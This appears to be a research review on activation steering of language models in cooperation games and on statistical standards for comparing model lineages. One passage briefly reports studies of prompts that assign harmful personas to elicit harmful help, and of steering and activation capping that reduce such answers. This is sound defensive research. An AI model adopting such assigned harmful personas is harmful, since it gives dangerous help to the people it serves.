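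Lu and colleagues tested this on 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still identifying themselves as AIs. Steering away from the assistant made the models take on the roles more fully. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also steered the models toward the assistant on 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful persona and then ask for harmful help. This significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, which ranged from 65.3 to 88.5 percent without steering.

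Steering away from the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A model steered away from the assistant could become more generous or more ruthless, so the prediction that this steering will reduce cooperation is less certain than the prediction that steering toward the assistant will increase it.

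### The same direction in base models

The axis seems to predate post-training, which makes it less informative about post-training's effects than if post-training had created it. Lu and colleagues fed the role answers from instruction-tuned Gemma into its base model and repeated the analysis. The three main directions of variation had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the tuned model. Both models processed the same text, which the tuned model had written, so the comparison shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters when processing their answers, but not that it would adopt the assistant persona by default.

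In a second test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis from their tuned versions and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With steering toward the assistant, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", the completions included more traits such as friendly and kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

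If steering along the axis raises cooperation in a chat model, the link between the persona and cooperation may come from pretraining. Post-training could still cause the chat model's behavior by making the assistant the default character. Separating these contributions requires steering the base model as well.

### Altruism vectors in economic games

Researchers have steered models in economic games, but mostly with vectors that represent a social trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas, each answered under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. They kept the pairs of answers that a judge model rated as clearly different in altruism, then subtracted the average selfish activations from the average altruistic ones. To steer the model, they added the resulting vector, multiplied by a coefficient β, at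 layer 20 of 28.

In the Dictator game, the model gave away $15 of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. In its explanations, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3.

Negative steering worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but at more negative values, offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations, or strong steering may disrupt the model. At high strengths in either direction, answers became less varied, the stated reasoning no longer matched the choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

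The steered model's explanations also did not always match its actions. In a game about compensating a player for an earlier loss, the judge's altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the amount offered rose by only 50%. In a Trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed the model, a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but also made it less willing to send money. It often proposed a cautious sum of about $30 to rebuild confidence. Researchers who measured cooperation in this game by rating the model's explanations would have wrongly concluded that the vector made the model more cooperative.

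In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the hidden-role games) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They compared pairs of Dictator-game prompts that differed only in whether one word described the player as generous or selfish, and picked the 2,048 features that differed most. On average, the model gave away 49.1 percent under the generous prompt, 22.1 percent under the selfish one and 46.4 percent with no persona. Most of the contrast therefore came from the selfish prompt reducing giving, since the model already split the money almost equally under the neutral prompt.

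The next experiment combined 655 of these features into one steering vector and applied it in other games with a neutral prompt. As investor in the Trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering. Contributions to the public-goods game and offers in the Ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions. The vector was built from the Dictator game but changed choices in several others, which a learned label or a habit specific to that game would not explain.

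The Trust game result is ambiguous because an investor may send money out of kindness or because it expects to get more back. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for altruism and for expecting altruism from others. The expectation vector changed the model's predictions about a partner more than the altruism vector did, so the two are at least partly distinct. An experiment on the assistant persona should likewise ask the steered model to predict what its partner will do. This would help distinguish a model that starts cooperating because it now expects cooperation from one that has become more willing to accept a lower payoff.

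In a separate intervention, Zhang and colleagues replaced selected feature values under the generous prompt with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features most associated with multistep reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a control set of equal size chosen at random from the other candidates. As a control for steering, they applied the steering vector to three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers barely changed. The puzzles are a fairly easy test, though, because each has one correct answer, while a game leaves the amount open. A better placebo would be a free numerical choice that affects nobody else, such as how many minutes to spend on a hobby.

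Altruism vectors are built by contrasting generous and selfish behavior, so they predictably change how much a model gives. This effect does not show where a chat model's cooperation comes from. It is still unknown whether a vector built from the assistant's identity, without reference to generosity, has the same effect.

### A cooperation direction in Llama-3-8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in cross-play games that large models stopped cooperating when paired with a defector. They also examined the activations of the defector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on prompts describing a prisoner's dilemma in which both players had repeatedly defected. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, and computed the probability of "Cooperate" as a share of the combined probability of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

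For most of the model's 32 layers, the reading favored "Defect". Near the end it moved sharply toward "Cooperate", and the last layer then partly or fully reversed this change. The larger models also had a late surge, but it survived better:

| Model | Late peak for "Cooperate" | Final reading |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95% | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97% | 59% |

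The final readings fit the models' play without step-by-step reasoning better than their play with it. Without reasoning, the 8B model defected and both larger models always cooperated. With reasoning, Llama-3-70B almost always defected against a copy of itself, although it has the highest final reading for "Cooperate". This contradicts the paper's own claim that the readings rank the models in the same order as their play with reasoning.

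The most relevant comparison for post-training is with the base version of Llama-3-8B, where the reading for "Cooperate" passed 60 percent by layer 13, peaked near 99 percent and did not fall at the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency exists before instruction tuning, which restrains it. The evidence supports this only modestly, because it comes from one model lineage and the base model's curve comes from an earlier set of prompts. The prompt also listed "Cooperate" first, so the curve may partly reflect a preference for the first label.

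The researchers then steered the tuned 8B model along a single direction. Before steering, the readout was 39 percent for "Cooperate". Adding the direction at three layers with strength −5 lowered it to about 0.5 percent, and strength +10 raised it to 82 percent. In another test, they fixed the activation's component along the direction at a chosen value *c*, in one layer and only at the last token:

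*h*(clamped) = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *c* × *v*

Here *v* has length 1, and *h*·*v* is the current component of *h* along *v*. As *c* increased from −30 to +30, the readout rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent. The text stayed fluent throughout, whereas steering every token damaged the text at +10 and reduced it to repetition at ±20.

There are four reasons to be careful with this result. First, the readout may not reflect what the model would do. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the unsteered model continued with "Please respond with your answer", so the two action words may have had very little probability at that point. Reporting their total probability would show whether they did.

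Second, two of the three random directions tested also had large effects. Moving the clamp from −30 to +30 changed the readout by about 68 and 82 percentage points for these two, compared with 92.5 for the chosen direction. Both lowered cooperation instead of raising it, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Many directions may therefore shift the decision when clamped at ±30, which weakens the claim that the chosen one is special.

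Third, the researchers extracted the direction again from new prompts and got three vectors that nearly matched each other but were almost at right angles to the original. With the clamp at +30, these vectors gave readouts of only 8 to 51 percent. The extraction method therefore doesn't reproduce the original direction on the current prompts.

Finally, the direction does not seem to represent cooperation in general. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Steering toward "Cooperate" shifted the model toward choosing the hare. The same steering had no graded effect in Battle of the Sexes.

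The wording of the action labels explains much of this. When the actions were labeled "Circle" and "Square", the late surge disappeared from the 8B model. It was also absent from six other games with these labels. In those games, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt, and the final reading favored whichever action filled the record of play. Neutral labels also changed behavior, with the three larger models cooperating only 0 to 39 percent of the time in six randomly generated social dilemmas. The apparent cooperative tendency was largely a response to the word "cooperate", and a chat model's persona could easily affect that response without affecting how the model treats a partner.

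### Controls for a steering experiment

Any large enough push can change a choice between two labels, so a steering experiment needs controls for the size of the push as well as its direction:

- Random directions: vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. Three are too few. With 99, an ordinary direction would have only a 1 percent chance of producing the largest effect of all 100.
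- Several strengths: at least two in each direction, because a single setting would miss reversals like the one in the Dictator game.
- Fluency: ordinary text at every strength, with a limit set before the games begin.
- Comprehension: the payoff questions, the obvious-action test and the minimum probability on the action labels, all checked at every strength.
- An unrelated persona: for example, the average vector for a chef minus the average for all roles, scaled to the same length. If this changes cooperation as much as the Assistant Axis does, the effect isn't specific to the assistant.
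- Position: steering every token changes how the model reads the rules, while steering only the last token before the choice mostly leaves that reading intact. An effect that appears only when every token is steered may come from misreading the game.

Persona vectors often point partly in the same direction, so a chef vector might also move the model toward or away from the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) deals with a similar problem by measuring how far random directions move a model along an axis between the assistant and the model's other personas. It fits a line that predicts this movement from each direction's cosine similarity with the axis, and counts only the movement beyond the prediction. When steering toward an unrelated persona in a game, it is simpler to first remove the part of the persona's vector that lies along the Assistant Axis.

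A direction found in the assistant may also affect other characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector for the assistant's preferences shifted choices under every persona prompt tested, and sometimes seemed to make an evil persona more evil. Repeating some games with the model playing a ruthless trader would show whether steering along the Assistant Axis replaces the active character or strengthens it.

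### When the axis already contains generosity

The assistant may be a generous character, so its axis could act partly as an altruism vector. Lu and colleagues compared the default assistant's average activations with vectors for 240 traits. "Generous" was among the five closest traits in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma, where the closest included calm, methodical and conscientious. This is some reason to expect the axis to overlap with generosity in Qwen and Llama, but the overlap needs to be measured directly, because the axis also depends on the roles whose activations the researchers subtracted.

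The set of roles could add to the problem. It includes narcissists, hoarders and tricksters, and subtracting selfish characters gives an axis that points toward generosity even if the assistant is no more generous than average. To test this, an experimenter could build a second axis from roles whose average altruism rating matches the assistant's. If both axes change cooperation equally, the original set of roles isn't responsible for the effect.

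Another approach is to remove the generosity component directly. If *g* is an altruism vector of length 1, the rest of the axis is

*v*(rest) = *v* − (*v*·*g*)*g*

Suppose the axis has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the altruism vector. A push of length 20 along the axis then includes a push of 6 along altruism. Suppose also that the full push raises cooperation by 12 percentage points, the altruism part alone by 9, and the rest alone by 2. Most of the effect would then come from the altruism part. The two separate effects need not add up exactly to the total, because later layers do not respond linearly.

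Even with this result, the persona could still matter. If developers trained the assistant to be generous, its generosity is one of the ways the persona produces cooperation. Removing that generosity tests only whether being the assistant matters beyond being generous. The removal may also be incomplete, since a model can represent generosity along more than one direction. Both results are therefore worth reporting.

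### Testing the axis in social dilemmas

No published study appears to have steered a model along the Assistant Axis in a social dilemma. The closest work uses a different direction or method. *MetaSteer* (2026) steers models toward five emotions in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) steers default, benevolent and malicious personas in three-player dilemmas, but it does so by adding system messages, which change the prompt.

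The missing experiment could use the three models from Lu and colleagues, who have published their code. The experimenter would steer each model with four vectors: the full axis, the axis without its altruism component, an altruism vector and a vector for an unrelated persona. Each would be applied at two strengths, with both positive and negative signs. The 99 random vectors need only the greater strength, again with both signs. Including the unsteered model, this makes 4 × 4 + 99 × 2 + 1 = 215 conditions per model.

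The main test can use the 256 single decisions from the ablation design, with neutral labels. Another 96 prompts would present the three dilemmas with the words "cooperate" and "defect" to measure their effect. Across all steering conditions, this makes 75,680 decisions per model, each needing only one run because the experimenter reads the action probabilities directly. The payoffs should give the unsteered model a cooperation rate between about 20 and 80 percent, so that steering can either raise or lower it.

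The primary outcome is the cooperation rate under steering toward the assistant minus the rate under steering away, at the greater strength and with neutral labels. The results could take several forms:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Cooperation rises toward the assistant and falls away from it, even without the altruism component | The persona supports cooperation through more than generosity |
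| Only the full axis and the altruism vector work | Generosity accounts for most of the effect |
| The axis works only with the words "cooperate" and "defect" | The persona affects the response to the words |
| Cooperation falls toward the assistant and rises away from it | The persona restrains cooperation |
| Both directions move the rate toward 50%, as random directions do | Steering disrupts the choice |
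| The model changes character but cooperates as often as before | This direction doesn't control cooperation in these games |

The last result would not rule out some influence of the persona. Lu and colleagues note that a straight line in activation space probably can't capture the whole assistant persona, and that part of it may lie in the weights without appearing in the activations.

Gemma has a public base version, so the experimenter can run the same test on it, provided the base model passes the comprehension checks. If steering toward the assistant raises cooperation by 10 points in both versions, the link between this direction and cooperation existed before post-training. If it raises cooperation only in the tuned model, post-training probably created or strengthened the link.

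Steering can also test how much of the difference between the base and tuned models comes from their positions on the axis. The experimenter measures both models' average positions on the same game prompts, then steers the tuned model to the base model's position. If the base model cooperates 50 percent of the time, the tuned model 70 percent and the steered tuned model 58 percent, steering has removed 12 of the 20 percentage points between them. Steering the tuned model equally far in random directions shows how much of that fall any disturbance of the same size would cause. This test is the closest steering comes to estimating an effect of post-training, but it can't identify which training stage or data caused the effect.

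A model can drift away from the assistant persona without any steering, so in long games it is useful to record the model's position on the axis in each round. This would show whether the model drifts as cooperation falls. Lu and colleagues saw all three models drift in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the model's own nature, while practical tasks such as coding kept them close to the assistant. A repeated game looks more like a practical task, but forty rounds of betrayal might still cause drift.

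If the model drifts away from the assistant persona as cooperation falls, activation capping can test whether the drift causes the fall. This method raises the activations' component along the assistant axis to a chosen minimum whenever it drops below that level. Lu and colleagues used capping to cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. In a social dilemma, the experimenter would compare capped and uncapped models when they can see two past rounds and when they can see forty. If capping reduces the extra decline in cooperation with the longer history, part of that decline comes from the model drifting away from the assistant persona.

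## Replicating across model families and judging the evidence

Steering Gemma or retraining Llama can show what affects cooperation in that one model. A general claim about post-training also covers lineages that nobody has tested, including some that don't exist yet. Supporting that claim requires repeating the experiment in more lineages rather than running thousands of extra rounds with the first.

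### Millions of rounds, seven observations

*Coopshift* compared seven lineages with short and long visible histories and recorded more than 3.5 million rounds, but its central result is based on seven numbers, one per lineage. Each number is an interaction contrast, calculated as the change in cooperation from short to long histories in the reward-tuned checkpoint minus the same change in its base model. The contrasts are −18.1, −14.3, −13.7, −10.7, −10.7, −5.7 and +4.8 percentage points, with a mean of −9.76 and a standard deviation (SD) of 7.47.

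Each number averages five runs, and the SD across repeated runs of one lineage was typically about 2 points. The SD across the seven lineages is 7.47 points, so the standard error of the mean is 7.47/√7 = 2.82 points. Playing unlimited more games with the same seven lineages would lower it only to 2.80.

Counting all 35 runs as independent would give a 95 percent interval from −12.2 to −7.3, about a third as wide as it should be. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a correction from survey research called the design effect:

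1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of observations per lineage and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same lineage. With five runs per lineage and a correlation of about 0.93, the design effect is 4.7, so the 35 runs carry about as much information as 35/4.7 = 7.4 independent ones. Extra training seeds have the same limit, since they only make the estimate for one base model more precise.

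The library *evalci* (2026) corrects standard errors for repeated samples and calculates how many test items are needed to compare two models, but a general claim about post-training requires calculating how many lineages to test. A regression on individual games can also work if it lets the effect of post-training vary by lineage. If only the baseline level varies by lineage, the regression still treats every round as separate evidence about the effect. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models in 54 languages, includes a varying effect of this kind for one of its predictors.

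These regressions are unreliable with few lineages. According to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent have a real rate of 8 to 12 percent in panels of 11 to 20 models. Taking one number per lineage and using the *t* distribution is simpler and accounts for the small sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive and not generalizing from them at all.

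### Why two tests of the same numbers disagree

With seven lineages, the *t* distribution gives a multiplier of 2.447. The 95 percent interval is −9.76 ± 2.447 × 2.82, or about −16.7 to −2.9 points. It excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence that the average effect is negative.

A sign test counts only the direction of each contrast. If positive and negative contrasts were equally likely, the chance of at least six negatives in seven would be (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The one-sided *t* test gives a p-value of 0.007.

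The tests disagree because the sign test ignores size. The single positive contrast is also the smallest of the seven, and the sign test gives it the same weight as SmolLM2's −18.1. The *t* test uses the sizes but assumes that they roughly follow a bell curve, which seven values are too few to check. A sign-flip test avoids that assumption by keeping the seven sizes and trying all 128 combinations of plus and minus signs. Only two combinations give a mean as low as the observed one, so the one-sided probability is 0.016. This result supports the *t* test, although the sign-flip test still assumes that positive and negative contrasts of the same size would be equally likely if there were no effect.

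More lineages would bring the tests closer together. The table assumes that the mean and SD stay the same and that six in seven lineages truly show a larger decline after post-training. The third column gives the chance that a two-sided *t* test would detect a smaller true effect of 5 points.

| Lineages | 95% interval | Chance of detecting 5 pp | Negatives the sign test needs | Chance that it gets them |
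|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −16.7 to −2.9 | About 30% | 7 of 7 | 34% |
| 14 | −14.1 to −5.4 | About 65% | 11 of 14 | 87% |
| 20 | −13.3 to −6.3 | About 80% | 15 of 20 | 94% |

A study of seven lineages can therefore find a large effect but will usually miss a moderate one. The further decline between the SFT and reward-tuned checkpoints has a mean of −2.82 and an SD of 4.37, so its interval runs from −6.9 to +1.2. If those figures are right, detecting this decline with 80 percent probability would take about 21 lineages. These calculations are uncertain because seven values are compatible with a true SD from about 5 to 16 points. With an SD of 12, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 47 lineages instead of 20.

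The interval describes the average over lineages. To predict the next single lineage, its own variation has to be added:

−9.76 ± 2.447 × 7.47 × √(1 + 1/7)

This gives a range from −29 to +10 points, so even if post-training strengthens the memory curse on average, its effect on the next model is hard to predict.

### When the average describes no lineage

In the public-goods game, the gap in contributions between the SFT checkpoint and the base model averages −20 points when forty rounds are visible, but no single lineage is close to that average. The gap is −63 points in DeepSeekMath, −62 in SmolLM2 and −61 in Tülu-3, but −3 in OLMo-3, +3 in InternLM2, +6 in Zephyr and +37 in Nemotron-Cascade.

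Liu and colleagues found that this gap varies far more between model lineages than between payoff settings within a lineage. Differences between the lineages' averages account for 91 percent of the variance (1,440 of 1,587 squared percentage points), and differences between payoff settings account for the other 9 percent. The split in the common-pool resource game is almost the same, at 90 to 10.

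In the public-goods game, Tülu-3's large drop and Zephyr's small rise both exceed the variation between their own repeated runs, so the lineages do differ. The 95 percent interval for the average across lineages runs from −58 to +17 points, which on its own could be mistaken for a small effect hidden by noise. When at least two lineages have clear effects in opposite directions, a report should give the results for each lineage first and the average second, if at all.

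A researcher can then look for a property that separates the groups. The three large drops come from the three lineages whose base models contributed about 99 percent of the time and may not have understood the game. The average is a fair summary of the history effect as long as it is reported with the one exception, InternLM2.

### Related families

All these intervals assume that the lineages are independent, but two lineages may share a base model, an instruction dataset or a stronger model that wrote their training examples. For instance, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and this may have passed on some of R1's preferences.

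Some lineages also share a developer. In *Coopshift*, Ai2 post-trained both OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, and Hugging Face post-trained both SmolLM2 and Zephyr. Averaging the history contrasts within each developer leaves five numbers with a mean of −8.8 and an interval from −18.3 to +0.7, which now includes zero. This test may be too strict, because sharing a developer didn't make Hugging Face's two lineages alike. They differ by 12 points, more than two unrelated lineages typically would. Still, the main result depends partly on treating the seven lineages as independent.

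Even models from different developers may not provide independent evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, and more accurate models made similar errors even without those links. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping web data and similar human-feedback training are possible reasons. Social choices may depend less on these influences than factual errors do, so the figures are only a warning that social behavior could be correlated too.

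The spread between lineages can't reveal this problem, because a shared influence moves them all in the same direction and makes them look consistent. If the contrasts for every pair of lineages had a correlation of 0.2, the correct margin of error for the history effect would be 11.5 points instead of 6.9, and the interval would include zero.

### Choosing a diverse set

Researchers should choose lineages before they see any game results. A workable rule has five steps:

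1. List every lineage with public base, SFT and reward-tuned checkpoints and documented ancestry, and keep those whose base model passes the comprehension checks.
2. Record the base model, the developer of the post-training, the size, the reward objective and any stronger model that wrote or ranked the training examples.
3. Use each base model once, and each post-training developer or stronger model at most twice.
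4. Fill the places so that each objective appears with at least two developers and two clearly different sizes.
5. If several lineages fit equally well, draw one at random.

By this rule, *Coopshift* covers base models well, with seven different ones, but covers size less well, with a range of only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its four DPO lineages are also the only ones from Ai2 and Hugging Face, so if they behaved differently from the RLHF lineages, the cause could be the training objective or the developers.

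The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports that larger models defected less than smaller ones from the same series, based on about 10,000 repeated games between more than 100 models. Although the source is informal, this pattern is a good reason not to assume that results from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Cooperation across providers and generations

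Most deployed agents run on closed models, and those differ enormously in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with neutral action labels in random order. Across the ten games that the paper classed as cooperation games, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved far more alike in coordination games and auctions.

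The two extremes come from different designs. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other, themselves and scripted opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only scripts. Its opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds before its choices, compared with 31 percent for GPT-5 Nano, although a model's own play affects how a script responds. Differences in opponents can't explain the whole gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano did so 2.1 percent of the time.

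They matter more for the gap between Anthropic's cheaper and frontier models, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time, 32 points less than Claude Opus 4.6. If half of each model's partners had just cooperated, and the models responded to them as they did in the experiment, the rates would be about 37 percent for Haiku and 49 percent for Opus, a gap of 12 points.

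Changes between generations are easier to compare within one product line and one design:

| Product line | Cooperation by generation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% → GPT-4.1: 38.5% → GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1% → GPT-5: 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% → GPT-5.3: 23.0% → GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% → 2.5: 28.5% → 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% → 3.1: 35.7% |
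| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0% → 4.6: 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4% → 4.6: 71.5% |

Affonso's summary of this as a fall at OpenAI and a rise at Google holds only for their smaller models. OpenAI's full-size models fell and then mostly recovered, and Google's Pro line declined. Differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for only about 36 percent of the variance in cooperation rates among the 20 models from these companies, although Affonso calls the provider the dominant predictor of cooperation. Most of the variance is between models from the same company, so one model's cooperation rate is not a reliable guide to the rates of its developer's other models.

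None of this identifies post-training as the cause. The developers of closed models rarely release the base models, and OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the size and the post-training together between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to the companies' alignment methods, but concedes that observational data can't identify the mechanism. A provider can also change a model without changing its name, a risk that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls version drift. An update between the two halves of an experiment could be mistaken for an effect of the experimenter's change.

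Experimenters can still use closed models to test how general a result is. They could give the models two and then forty visible rounds, as in *Coopshift*. If cooperation did not fall, the memory curse would not extend to those agents. A drop could come from either pretraining or post-training. Such tests are affordable, since Affonso's whole study cost $1,950.

### Committing to a plan

Testing several families does not protect against selective reporting, because a researcher can choose which ones to report. The public-goods results include three lineages in which contributions fell by 61 to 63 points after SFT and three others in which they rose. A paper that reported only one of these groups could convincingly claim an effect that replicates across three model families.

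Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates toward it. She ran 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question and analysis, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Researchers who study people can also vary their designs and analyses, but each attempt takes time and money. Another run with a language model takes seconds, and readers of the paper can't tell it happened.

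Her remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should list the games, prompts and settings, and disclose the pilot tests, including how many prompts the researcher tried and on which models. For a study of post-training, it should also list the lineages.

Preregistering a plan offers less protection if the researcher can secretly run the experiment first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose running the final test on the first eligible model released after the registration. They tried 11 prompt and sampling setups on 20 models in two text-labeling tasks where the true effect was known to be zero. When a setup produced a false effect in one model, the effect did not carry over to the next model in 73.9 percent of cases in one task and 72.7 percent in the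 other. In a preregistered trial, six of the seven setups that had produced a false effect in the previous model did not produce one in the new model. The method reduces the problem but does not remove it, since more than a quarter of the false effects in the larger test carried over.

The same idea works for lineages, but one new lineage is too few. If lineages vary as much as those in *Coopshift*, about one in ten would show an effect of the opposite sign even if the average effect is real. A plan could commit to testing the next five lineages with three public checkpoints each. It needs eligibility rules precise enough for an outsider to apply to new releases, and a rule for dropping a model that gives too many invalid answers.

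The plan also needs secondary outcomes, because models with similar cooperation rates can behave in opposite ways. In Affonso's study, GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated in 15.1 percent of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 19.9 percent. But GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated more often after its partner had cooperated (35.0 percent) than after a defection (5.9 percent), while Llama cooperated less often after cooperation (14.3 percent) than after a defection (22.2 percent). It would be useful to measure how agents respond to their partner's last move, how they respond to payoffs, and how much the group earns.

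With few lineages, correcting for multiple tests can make it impossible for any result to reach significance. If seven games are tested separately, Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in *evalci*, requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be at most 0.05/7 = 0.0071. A one-sided sign test on seven lineages gives 1/128 = 0.0078 even if all seven agree, so no game could pass. The main test should therefore use one average across games.

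Liu and colleagues give each lineage and each two-action game equal weight in that average. Weighting by payoff setting would count the common-pool resource game, which has 16 settings, twice as much as the public-goods game, which has eight. Counting every available checkpoint would give Nemotron-Cascade extra influence just because NVIDIA published more checkpoints for it. Equal weighting is also a choice, and releasing the results for each run, game and lineage lets others try different weights.

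The release should also include the full prompts and the identity of every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues list the repository names of all 21 checkpoints, which lets readers spot a small mismatch. They tested the standard release of SmolLM2's base model, but the documentation for the SFT checkpoint lists a long-context version as its parent. Repository contents can change, so Vaccaro recommends recording the checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint of its exact files) and any compression of the weights. For a closed model, the best available record is the full version name and the dates of access.
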